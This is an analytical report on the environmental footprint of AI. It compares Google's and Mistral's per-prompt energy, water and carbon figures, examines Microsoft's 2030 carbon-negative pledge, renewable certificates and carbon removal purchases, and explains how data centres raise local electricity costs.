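Mistral used life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects across the stages of its life. The consultancy Carbone 4 reports in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) that it carried out the study for Mistral with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. The study covered hardware manufacture and the model's training and use. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

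Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these totals for the model Mistral Large 2 as of January 2025:

- 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent
- 281,000 cubic metres of water
- 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each metal or mineral by its scarcity (extracting about 280 kilograms of gold would have the same effect)

Mistral presents these totals as the footprint of training, but also says the model had reached them "after 18 months of usage", so they may include some use by customers.

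Mistral reports 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, 45 millilitres of water and 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent for a single 400-token response from Le Chat, its AI assistant. A token is a short piece of text, and 400 tokens are roughly 300 English words. Like Google, Mistral excluded the user's device from these figures.

The 20,400 tonnes from training equal the emissions from about 18 billion responses at 1.14 grams each. If a model gives only one billion responses before its developer retires it, training adds about 20 grams to each. After 100 billion responses, training adds only 0.2 grams to each. A developer that replaces its models every few months therefore has a particular reason to publish training figures, because each model's training emissions are spread over a shorter period of use.

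Mistral calls the study a first approximation. Nobody had compiled a reliable inventory of what goes into making a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, so the assessors had to estimate a significant part of the total. They also found that a model ten times larger has roughly ten times the impact for the same amount of text, so a customer can cut its footprint by choosing the smallest model that does the job.

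### Why the two sets of figures cannot be compared

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure describes | The median text prompt to Gemini | A 400-token response from Le Chat |
| Length of the answer | Not stated | 400 tokens |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not stated |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Emissions from electricity | Market-based | Location-based |
| Water | 0.26 mL, for cooling data centres | 45 mL, across the life cycle |
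| Making the hardware | Carbon only | Carbon, water and materials |
| Training | Excluded | Published as a separate total |
| Outside review | None | Two consultancies |

Different carbon accounting methods explain a factor of about three in the gap between Google's and Mistral's emissions figures. Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean power it has contracted to buy, while location-based accounting uses the local grid's actual mix. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's 2024 average was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour by the market-based method and 345 by the location-based one. Using the location-based average, Google's median prompt causes about 0.09 grams of emissions, and Mistral's response still causes 12 times as much.

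The rest of the gap could come from a longer answer, a larger model, a dirtier grid or busier machines at Google. Mistral did not publish an energy figure, so readers cannot even separate the electricity that each answer needs from the emissions of the power plants that supply it.

### Objections to Google's method

Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and de Vries (now de Vries-Gao), two of the researchers whose work Google cited, criticised its paper as soon as it appeared. Calma reports their objections in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. The most prominent is that Google counted only the water that evaporates at its data centres, and left out the water that gas and nuclear power plants evaporate to produce the electricity those centres use.

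Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water for the median Gemini prompt leaves out indirect water use, which is a serious omission. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that 60% of data centres' water use is indirect. If the same share applies to Gemini, the median prompt uses about 0.65 millilitres.

But even 0.65 millilitres is tiny, and far below the 50 millilitres at the top of the range in Ren's own research. The 50-millilitre estimate was for GPT-3, a much older model, and includes water used at power plants. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* nevertheless presents it as the result of adding indirect water to Gemini's figure. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley complains, with some justification, that Calma's article gives no figure for the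 water Google is supposedly hiding.

Google replied to the critics in a statement quoted by ITdaily, calling the Riverside research "flawed" and saying it aimed to provide a clear and repeatable way to compare the "operational footprint" of AI. That aim is a good reason to report cooling water separately, since a company controls its own cooling system and the water comes from the local supply. But it doesn't justify comparing that figure with estimates that include water used by power plants, as Elsworth and colleagues did when they described their result as orders of magnitude lower.

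Ren and de Vries-Gao also wanted Google to publish location-based emissions. Readers can calculate these from the paper, but those who see only the headline figure of 0.03 grams per prompt won't know that the location-based figure is three times as high.

Their objection to the median is harder to answer. Earlier researchers had mostly used averages, so Google was comparing its median prompt with figures that included the most demanding prompts. Ren also criticised Google for not publishing the length of the median prompt. Without it, nobody can run a prompt of the same length on a rival model and compare the results.

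Elsworth and colleagues left the measurement of training to future work. That is reasonable in a paper about everyday use, but a company describing the footprint of its AI in answer to the OECD would need measurements of both training and use.

### How energy per prompt can fall while the total rises

De Vries-Gao's broadest criticism was that Google's total consumption had kept growing. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how total consumption can grow at a company that offers both short chats and AI agents, even when every type of task becomes more efficient.

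| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats per day | 100 million at 1 Wh | 200 million at 0.25 Wh |
| Agent tasks per day | 1 million at 50 Wh | 10 million at 25 Wh |
| Energy for chats | 100 MWh | 50 MWh |
| Energy for agent tasks | 50 MWh | 250 MWh |
| Total energy per day | 150 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Median per request | 1 Wh | 0.25 Wh |
| Average per request | 1.49 Wh | 1.43 Wh |

The company could truthfully announce that its median request uses 75% less energy, even though its electricity use has doubled. Agent tasks make up less than 5% of requests in the second year but use five sixths of the energy. The average is a better guide than the median because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the total. But even the average falls slightly, so readers also need the total.

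New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that the company's data centres used 11.8 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of almost 39%. At 0.24 Wh per text prompt, that increase would power about 49 trillion prompts a year, or 16 a day for every person on Earth, so ordinary prompts to Gemini can't explain much of it.

Joshi (2026) says in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* that generative AI almost certainly caused the growth. That is plausible, but the computing involved could include training, video generation, AI answers in other Google products and the models that cloud customers run. The per-prompt figure doesn't help readers divide the total among these uses.

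Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions all reached record levels in 2025, although its data centres had become more efficient. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google emphasises that its operational emissions fell by 2% that year. Both can be true because operational emissions exclude those of suppliers.

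Google would have used even more electricity without its efficiency improvements if people had still sent just as many prompts. But cheaper prompts also make it affordable to put AI into every search page or let an agent work for hours. When this extra use outweighs the original saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox. To find out how much efficiency contributed to the growth, a researcher would need to know how Google's prices and product decisions would have differed without the improvements, and most of that information is available only to Google.

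### Newer measurements for reasoning models and agents

The short text prompt has also become a less useful unit since 2025, because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use* (February 2025), Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 Wh, but warned that reasoning models could need substantially more. The Global Footprint Network note gives a median of 3.91 Wh for reasoning queries that produce about 5,000 tokens, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. Such estimates are rough, but this median is 16 times Google's figure.

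Agents may increase the difference further. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The median researcher at OpenAI produced over 50 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's researchers are not typical users, but other people's work may be changing in the same direction.

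Google's figure is now out of date. *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a Google web page published after the company's 2026 environmental report, still cites the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Google adds there that energy per prompt may change with new models and user behaviour, and that the estimates "have not been independently verified". The estimate of five drops of water per prompt was still in the news in November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026) returned to the dispute about power plants in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

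OpenAI has published the best answer so far to Google's critics. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given only a bare figure of 0.34 Wh for the average query, as Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, records. On 9 December 2026 Chun, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Water and Energy Use*, set out a full method. They sampled 0.1% of ChatGPT and Codex queries from July 2026, including images and audio, and traced each to the servers that handled it. The median query used:

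- 0.33 Wh of electricity
- 0.002 millilitres of water at the data centre
- 0.91 millilitres of water at power plants
- enough fossil-fuelled power to emit 0.15 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent

Power plants account for nearly all of OpenAI's water use, so counting only data-centre cooling would leave out over 99% of it. For US sites, Chun and colleagues calculated emissions from the regional grid in the hour when each request ran. They also give averages and figures for the most demanding tenth of queries, and discuss how to allocate the energy used in training. Their median combines ChatGPT and Codex, so it may be a poor guide to a long agent task if short chats are far more common.

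OpenAI rents its data centres. It obtained records from three cloud providers covering over a quarter of the capacity it uses to answer queries, so the result depends on how typical those sites are. The study still shows that a developer can measure its footprint without owning the data centres, which makes renting them a weaker excuse for leaving the environment out of an answer to the OECD.

Outsiders can also make estimates for companies that publish nothing. For Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, researchers measured open models on known hardware and matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. The estimates cover both chats and agent sessions, and include idle capacity, cooling and data-centre construction.

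Such estimates depend heavily on the settings. By default, Sustainable AI Group assumes that on-site gas generators supply the electricity, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly seven times the market-based figure Google used. Users can change this setting, but the estimate still relies on an approximate match between models, not a real measurement.

### The missing measurement standard

Elsworth and colleagues give a good example of why developers need a common standard. For the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, one existing benchmark implies about 0.28 Wh per prompt and another about 1.7 Wh, a sixfold difference. Measurements can depend heavily on batching, in which a chip handles many people's requests at once. A researcher who tests one request at a time will usually find a higher figure per prompt than a company that runs its machines with full batches.

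Mistral followed the international ISO 14040 and 14044 standards for life-cycle assessment, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's product standard, and a method for "frugal AI" from AFNOR, the French standards body. A company can follow general standards like these and still choose its own unit, such as a 400-token response or a full day's work by an agent. Mistral wrote in 2025 that no standard existed for the environmental accounting of language models. Developers were still choosing their own boundaries in December 2026, when Chun and colleagues noted that public estimates "disagree about what should count".

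Google and Mistral have each proposed their own approach as a basis for a standard. Google's approach is stronger on the details of everyday operation, especially idle machines, while Mistral's is stronger on training, materials and location-based emissions. Mistral also suggests making it mandatory to report the total impact of training and the additional impact of each use.

A combined standard could specify a few tasks of known length, such as a short answer, a reasoning problem and an hour of agent work. Developers would report the energy each one uses before converting it to carbon or water. They would also need to publish a company-wide total for AI, because figures for standard tasks don't show how many tasks people run.

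### When efficiency research counts as reducing a risk

Developers pay for electricity and chips, so they have a strong commercial reason to improve efficiency whether or not they care about the environment. This work still seems to belong in an answer about reducing risks, since a saving made for profit avoids as much carbon as one made for environmental reasons. But most such savings fail the additionality test, because developers would have made them anyway.

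Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that clean power and efficient hardware and software "avoided" over 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, five times the emissions the company reported for its suppliers and the rest of its value chain. Google calculates this amount by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action, and it includes steps that it took "as part of normal operations". The scenario is unrealistic because Google couldn't have afforded to offer so many prompts if each one still used as much energy as in 2024.

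The two measurement projects do better on some of the six tests than on others:

| Test | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Strong: measures a harm from Google's own AI | Strong: measures a harm from Mistral's own AI |
| Scale | One product's text prompts, without their number | One whole model, including training |
| Additionality | High for the measurements, low for most efficiency gains | High for the measurements |
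| Result | Large fall per prompt, but rising company totals | A starting point, with no reduction reported |
| Checkability | Detailed method, closed data, no outside verification | Outside review, but only summary figures and no energy figure |
| Continuity | Two dates, the later one May 2025 | One assessment, with a promise of updates |

Measurement passes the additionality test more easily than efficiency does because it brings in little direct revenue and only the company has the data. But neither Google nor Mistral has shown that anyone has used its figures, for example in government purchasing rules that consider a model's footprint, as Mistral recommends.

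Efficiency research goes beyond ordinary cost-cutting when a company publishes a technique for competitors to use, because the savings extend to data centres it doesn't own and the company gives up part of its commercial advantage. Google has published many of its methods, and could strengthen its answer by estimating how widely other developers use them.

The clearest cases are those where the company pays more to reduce a harm. Data centres often use water for cooling because it takes less electricity than air cooling. Google has promised that its new data centres in places with severe water shortages will normally use air cooling, so it may have to pay for extra power there. It could report the water saved, the extra electricity used and the cost of that electricity for each of these sites.

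## Microsoft's carbon pledge and its spending on clean power

Developers' total electricity use has kept growing despite more efficient chips and models, so the largest companies also pay for cleaner power. Microsoft's effort is unusually easy to follow because it has a starting point, a deadline and six years of figures. In 2020, the company promised to become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the atmosphere each year than it emits. It also promised to remove all its historic emissions by 2050, as Bloomberg noted in *Microsoft Inks Record Carbon Removal Deals as Emissions Rise* (2025).

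Halfway to the deadline for its carbon pledge, Microsoft's emissions were 58% higher than when it started. They might have grown even more without its spending on clean power. How much more depends partly on how one counts the emissions from electricity.

### Emissions since 2020

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives the following figures, here in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each fiscal year ends in June.

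| Fiscal year | Total | Change since 2020 | Capital goods | Purchased electricity, market-based | Purchased electricity, location-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.9 | – | 3.4 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 2021 | 13.8 | +7% | 4.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 13.6 | +6% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| 2023 | 16.1 | +25% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 16.2 | +26% | 6.3 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| 2025 | 20.3 | +58% | 9.0 | 2.7 | 12.0 |

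The total includes the market-based figure for electricity, not the location-based one.

Of these columns, capital goods comes closest to isolating the construction of data centres. It covers the making of long-lasting things such as buildings, servers and cooling equipment. Emissions from capital goods grew by 5.6 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025, equal to about three quarters of the increase in total emissions. Some of that growth came from offices and other equipment, but data centres are surely the main cause.

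Microsoft also publishes a higher emissions total of 21.1 million tonnes for 2025, 62% above 2020. It calculates this total strictly by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies use. It gets the lower total, which it features in its main report, by subtracting emissions to account for certificates for cleaner aviation and shipping fuel, and for the renewable electricity it buys to cover customers' use of its devices.

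Microsoft's emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen by 18% since 2020. But warming depends on total emissions, and Microsoft's will probably keep rising for a while. The latest figures stop in June 2025, and in May 2026 GeekWire reported that Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in a year on capital projects, mostly data centres and hardware.

### How the same data centre can emit 400,000 tonnes or none

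The two methods of counting emissions from electricity have these formulas:

- Location-based emissions = electricity used × the average emissions of the local grid
- Market-based emissions = (electricity under contract × the emissions of the contracted source) + (remaining electricity × the emissions of the residual mix)

The residual mix is the electricity left on the grid after other customers have claimed clean power, so it is usually dirtier than the grid average.

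A company needs certificates to claim that it uses clean power. A wind or solar farm receives one for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates, and can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. Certificates sold separately are called unbundled.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a data centre uses 1 million MWh a year, the local grid emits 0.40 tonnes per MWh on average, and the residual mix emits 0.45.

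| Certificates bought | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 tonnes | 450,000 tonnes |
| 600,000 | 400,000 tonnes | 180,000 tonnes |
| 1 million | 400,000 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

The data centre draws the same electricity from the same wires in all three cases. Real figures can differ just as much. For North America in 2025, Microsoft reports emissions of 6.27 million tonnes by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based method.

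The choice of method also explains why Microsoft's latest report showed emissions from purchased electricity rising by 945% in a year, although electricity use grew by only 24%, as Axios reported in *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). By the location-based method, emissions rose by 21%. Most of the jump happened because Microsoft stopped buying unbundled certificates from existing plants. It announced that decision in February 2025, according to Trellis' *Microsoft pivots as AI makes emissions cuts harder* (2025). About three quarters of the increase was in Asia.

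Microsoft's reported emissions therefore rose so sharply in the latest year partly because it gave up a practice that had lowered them. If the total used the location-based figure for electricity and nothing else changed, emissions would have risen by 14% in the latest year instead of 25%, but by 77% since 2020 instead of 58%.

Microsoft says it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with its 2.7 million tonnes of emissions from electricity. The 100% counts the renewable share of the ordinary grid supply. Long-term contracts, on-site generation and similar arrangements covered 34.5 million of the 37 million MWh it used, or about 93%.

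### When a contract leads to a new plant

A wind farm costs a lot to build and very little to run, so its developer has to borrow most of the money before earning any. Lenders want to know what the electricity will sell for. If the developer needs $40 per MWh to repay its loans and wholesale prices could be anywhere between $20 and $60, a cautious bank might refuse to lend. If Microsoft signs a contract to pay $42 per MWh for 15 years, called a power purchase agreement, the bank can count on the income and the developer can start building.

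An unbundled certificate from a plant that is already running usually has no such effect. Once a wind farm is built, the wind is free, so the owner will sell as much electricity as possible whether or not someone pays another $2 for the certificate. Buying certificates could matter if it kept an old plant from closing, or if developers could rely on high certificate prices for many years, but one-off purchases seldom give them that assurance.

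Research supports this distinction. Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014), in *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, modelled the finances of American wind projects and concluded that voluntary certificate sales were unlikely to have changed investors' decisions. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, examined 115 companies with climate targets, which together had reported a 31% fall in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. When the certificates were excluded, the fall was about 10%.

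So Microsoft was right to stop buying them, even though its reported emissions rose. S&P Global (2026) notes that critics have long called the practice greenwashing.

Long-term contracts are better, but they don't guarantee an additional plant either. If Amazon would have signed with the same wind farm a month later, Microsoft's contract only changed which company received the certificates. Finding another buyer seems more likely now than in 2020, because several technology companies are competing for a limited number of projects with permission to connect to the grid. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), Microsoft says its contracts are generally for new projects in which its financial involvement is "critical". This claim would be more convincing if the company named the projects that had failed to find another buyer.

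Microsoft's agreement to buy power from the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, passes this test fairly well. The reactor's owner shut it in 2019 because it was losing money. Microsoft's commitment gave the new owner, Constellation, a reason to restart it. Another technology company might have made a similar offer later, but nobody had in the five years before Microsoft's.

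### Matching electricity by the hour

Even a contract for a new plant can leave a data centre dependent on gas or coal at night. For example, a data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 2,400 MWh a day. If its owner contracts with a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day, the farm also generates 2,400 MWh, so the match is 100% by the usual annual accounting. But the data centre can use only 100 MW of the solar power in each of those eight hours, so the hourly match is 800 MWh out of 2,400, or 33%. The surplus displaces other generation during the day, but it may displace very little if the grid already has plenty of solar power at noon.

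*System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (Xu, Manocha and colleagues, 2024) simulated how companies' electricity purchases would affect which plants investors build. It found that annual matching had little effect on long-run emissions, because the contracted wind and solar farms mostly replaced ones that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching did reduce emissions, but it was considerably more expensive because buyers had to pay for batteries or for plants that can run at night.

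These results come from a model and depend on how easily developers could have found other customers. Amazon and Meta have instead favoured building clean power wherever it displaces the most emissions, even on a distant grid. A solar farm in a region that relies on coal may well displace more emissions than a battery in California. But buyers have to estimate the emissions they displaced, which is harder to verify than an hourly match.

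In 2021, Microsoft adopted an hourly clean-power target for 2030. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* reported that the company was considering delaying or abandoning it, citing people with knowledge of the matter. When GeekWire asked about the target in July, Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, declined to confirm the commitment.

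The target may matter more if the accounting rules change. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its standard for purchased electricity. Its draft, open for consultation from October 2025 to January 2026, would keep both the location-based and market-based figures. A company could use a contract to lower its market-based figure only if the plant generated electricity in the same hour the company used it and was on a grid that could deliver it to the company. The draft included exemptions for smaller companies and possible protection for existing contracts. At the time of the consultation, the Protocol planned to publish the final standard in 2027.

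Under such a rule, Microsoft could no longer count surplus solar power from noon against the electricity it uses at midnight, so its figure of 1,232 tonnes for North America would probably be much higher.

### Money committed, money spent and emissions avoided

In 2025, Microsoft told the OECD about two investments that directly concern emissions from its data centres: the Brookfield power agreement and low-carbon building materials. Microsoft also has a climate fund and buys carbon removal.

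| Investment | Committed | Spent or delivered | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookfield agreement | Up to 10.5 GW | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| All renewable power contracts, including Brookfield | Up to 40 GW | 19 GW online | Part of a modelled 14 million tonnes avoided in 2025 |
| Climate Innovation Fund | $1 billion | $815 million allocated | No total |
| Carbon removal contracts added in 2025 | 45 million tonnes over three decades | Mostly still to come | None until suppliers deliver |
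| Low-carbon materials | 30% less carbon in each data-centre design | Timber buildings and concrete tests | Up to 35% less for the structure of a timber building |

The Brookfield agreement, signed in 2024, is a framework for future projects. If Brookfield builds all 10.5 GW and the plants run at an average of 30% of capacity, they will produce about 28 million MWh a year, three quarters of the electricity Microsoft used in 2025. That would avoid 11 million tonnes of emissions a year if all of it replaced gas power at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, but none if other customers would have paid for the same plants. Readers cannot work out where in that range the actual figure falls from the contract's capacity or price.

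Microsoft estimates that its emissions would have reached 34 million tonnes in 2025, instead of 20 million, without four measures: carbon-free electricity, cleaner fuels, more efficient Xbox consoles and lower-carbon Surface devices. It calls the estimate "directional" and excludes it from its official totals. The estimated reduction is probably too high, because it credits Microsoft with its renewable purchases without accounting for plants that other buyers would have financed.

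The Climate Innovation Fund invests in young companies that make products such as low-carbon materials and synthetic aviation fuel. It has allocated its $815 million to 67 recipients since 2020. That is less than 0.5% of the $190 billion that Microsoft expected to spend on capital projects in one year, though a few million dollars can be decisive for a company with no customers.

Microsoft says the recipients went on to attract billions of dollars from others. For example, it was the lead private investor in a facility for clean energy in Southeast Asia that has since mobilised $230 million in private money. Microsoft describes this as over 100 times its initial contribution, which was therefore less than $2.3 million. An early investor may persuade others to follow, but such claims need care because several partners can claim the same total, as with jointly run training courses.

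Microsoft has a seven-year contract with Stegra, which is building a plant in northern Sweden to make steel with up to 95% lower emissions than ordinary steel. The contract includes certificates for the steel's environmental benefits. Microsoft has also finished field tests of two kinds of concrete that replace some of the cement with slag or recycled glass, and plans to try them in some of its data centres. These materials only reduce emissions from the buildings, while capital goods also include the servers inside them. Emissions from capital goods rose by 44% in 2025, so any savings from better materials were small compared with the emissions from construction.

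### Buying carbon removal before there was a market

To become carbon negative, Microsoft has to remove a little more carbon than it emits in 2030. It buys credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide taken out of the air. Most of its credits come from planting or restoring forests, and from burning plant material for energy, then capturing the carbon dioxide and burying it. Microsoft has also made small test purchases of credits from newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air.

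Microsoft's carbon removal purchases are probably the best evidence that its money has made a difference. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft accounted for 96% of the carbon removal market in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. With so little demand from other buyers, it is hard to argue that someone else would have bought the same credits. Microsoft also signs 10- to 15-year contracts for engineered projects, which help suppliers borrow, just as a power purchase agreement helps a wind farm.

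A contract for carbon removal is a supplier's promise to remove carbon later. Microsoft says engineered projects commonly take three or four years from the decision to build to commercial operation, and that trees take four to six years to absorb much carbon, even in good conditions. Many of the projects it added in 2025 will therefore have removed little by 2030. Forests can also burn and release the carbon they have stored.

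In June 2026, the Canadian company Deep Sky delivered verified carbon credits from direct air capture to Microsoft and the Royal Bank of Canada, the first such delivery by a North American company, as Stephenson (2026) reported in *Canadian company delivers North America's first direct air capture carbon credits*.

Microsoft has still contracted far too little carbon removal to meet its pledge. Spread evenly over three decades, the 45 million tonnes contracted in 2025 come to 1.5 million tonnes a year, about 7% of the company's 2025 emissions. Earlier contracts will add to this, as Microsoft had agreed to buy nearly 30 million tonnes by mid-2025, according to its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025). Even if the two amounts don't overlap, together they average only 2.5 million tonnes a year.

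The gap seems to be due more to limited supply than to cost. Suppliers can't yet deliver 20 million good removal credits a year at any price close to $150 per tonne. At that assumed price, removing 20 million tonnes would cost $3 billion a year, less than 2% of Microsoft's expected capital spending.

The slowdown in Microsoft's purchases was therefore a setback. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* cited two people who said employees had told developers by phone that purchases were on hold, in one case for financial reasons. Nakagawa replied that the programme had not ended. She told S&P Global that the company had adjusted the pace of its buying as part of a "disciplined approach".

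Microsoft has signed at least one deal since then. In *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*, Servan (2026) reported in June that Microsoft would buy nearly 37,000 tonnes of carbon removal from Alt Carbon, an Indian company that spreads crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers. That is less than a thousandth of what Microsoft contracted in 2025.

Giana Amador of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, told Axios that the industry would survive the pause because Microsoft's existing contracts will support projects for several years (*Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow*, 2026). In June, other companies, including Google, Anthropic and Salesforce, pledged nearly $1 billion for future credits (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). If they keep that pledge, Microsoft will have helped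 to create a market that can survive without it.

### Whether the 2030 goal still stands

Microsoft has not formally changed its main goal of being carbon negative by 2030. It restated the goal in July 2026, and Nakagawa told GeekWire that the company was still focused on it. But she declined to tell Axios directly that Microsoft was on track, saying instead that many sustainability solutions were not growing fast enough to keep up with AI.

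The Science Based Targets initiative assesses companies' climate goals. In 2024 it withdrew its recognition of a related Microsoft commitment, to reach net-zero emissions, after the company failed to submit a plan that met the initiative's standard, according to the trade publication Trellis. Nearly 250 companies lost recognition in the same way. Microsoft kept its nearer-term targets with the initiative.

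The strongest reason to doubt the 2030 goal is a new gas plant in Texas, which Microsoft and the oil company Chevron announced in June 2026. GeekWire reports that the plant will have a capacity of 2.67 GW and will supply a Microsoft data-centre complex for 20 years. If it runs at 80% of capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, it will produce about 7.5 million tonnes a year, more than a third of Microsoft's total emissions in 2025.

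Nakagawa defended the plant, saying Microsoft needs reliable power quickly in places where the grid can't supply it, and noted that the company has contracted for 4.7 GW of renewable power in Texas. A spokesperson said the company was looking at ways to reduce or offset the emissions. These are reasonable explanations for choosing gas in a race to build data centres, but they don't explain how Microsoft can be carbon negative a few years later. It would need either to capture the plant's emissions or to buy several times as much carbon removal each year as its present contracts provide.

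Critics had faulted Microsoft's climate record before the gas deal. In *The life and death of Microsoft's Moonshot*, Joshi declared the pledge dead as of May 2025 and blamed generative AI. The campaign group Stand.earth argued in *Ctrl-Alt-Incomplete* that the company's growth had depended on a significant rise in emissions and that its climate policies had large gaps. ClimateAction.Tech's *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026) is collecting signatures from organisations that use the company's software, but has only a few dozen so far.

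Microsoft set a harder goal than most companies and published the evidence that it was falling behind. A company that had promised less would look better. But Microsoft made the pledge voluntarily and benefited from the publicity. It also chose how fast to build data centres, so AI's growth was not an outside event that interfered with its plans.

### Google, Amazon and the six tests

The other large data-centre owners also report rising emissions. In their latest reports, emissions rose by 18% at Google and 16% at Amazon, compared with 25% at Microsoft, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. The ranking means little because Amazon's total includes its delivery business and Microsoft's decision about certificates inflated its increase.

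The companies' electricity goals are more revealing. Amazon and Microsoft have both matched their annual consumption with renewable purchases. Google set a 2030 target of matching its consumption with clean power every hour, and it has published the share it achieves on each grid where it operates, including the poor results. Readers can see from these results where Google still depends on fossil fuels, which a company-wide figure of 100% hides.

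| Test | Microsoft's climate spending |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Strong: most of it targets emissions from Microsoft's own data centres and supply chain |
| Scale | Very large for power contracts; small for the climate fund and for removal, compared with the company's growth |
| Additionality | High for early carbon removal and the reactor restart; uncertain for many power contracts; very low for the certificates it used to buy |
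| Result | Emissions 58% above 2020; avoided emissions only modelled |
| Checkability | Strong for emissions, with both accounting methods published; weak for individual contracts |
| Continuity | Strong: the same main measures every year since 2020, with corrections to earlier years |

Microsoft does better on the last two tests than it did with its training programmes, where it changed its definitions and deadlines. However, its corrections to past years make some comparisons awkward. Emissions in 2024 were 23.4% above the 2020 level in its 2025 report, but are 26% above it in the current data. The company gives the reasons for such changes in footnotes and recalculates earlier years to keep the series comparable.

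Microsoft has also begun to publish electricity use for individual data-centre locations. The largest, at Boydton in Virginia, used more than 3 million MWh in 2025. Anyone can multiply that figure by the Virginia grid's emissions per MWh to calculate the site's location-based emissions without relying on Microsoft's contracts or certificates.

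## Promises to cover data centres' costs to local communities

Data centres can raise their neighbours' bills even when the company that runs them matches all its electricity use with clean power. They may need new power lines and water pipes, and they compete with households for electricity and water when either is scarce. In their 2025 answers to question 6d, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google gave no examples of paying these costs. By the end of 2026, all four had promised to cover at least some of them.

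### How a data centre changes other people's bills

A utility may have to build lines, substations and power plants to serve a new data centre. It usually recovers the money through the rates it charges all its customers, and a state commission has to approve those rates. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, customers in seven states are covering $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024.

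But a data centre also pays towards the grid that already exists, so it can lower other people's bills as well as raise them. Suppose a utility's grid costs $500 million a year and its customers use 10 million MWh, and that everyone pays the same rate. A data centre then asks for 2.5 million MWh. The figures are invented:

| Situation | Yearly cost of the grid | Electricity sold | Share paid by a household using 10 MWh |
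|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $500 million | 10 million MWh | $500 |
| It needs little new equipment | $550 million | 12.5 million MWh | $440 |
| It needs a lot of new equipment | $750 million | 12.5 million MWh | $600 |
| The utility builds all that equipment, but the data centre never opens | $750 million | 10 million MWh | $750 |

The household gains if the new equipment costs less than $125 million a year and loses if it costs more. In the worst case, it pays for power lines and power plants that nobody uses.

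Data centres can also push up the price of power itself. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power plants offer to be available to meet forecast peak demand. Every megawatt bought in an auction costs the same, so extra demand from data centres can raise the price of the capacity households need too.

The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) reports that capacity prices rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29. For a household that needs 2 kW at peak demand, this would raise the annual cost of capacity from about $21 to $237. Techstrong.it reports that the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72 without a temporary price cap, which would have brought the household's annual cost to about $405.

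Data centres caused only part of this increase. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's market, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's $16.4 billion. At that share, they would account for about $90 of the household's $237.

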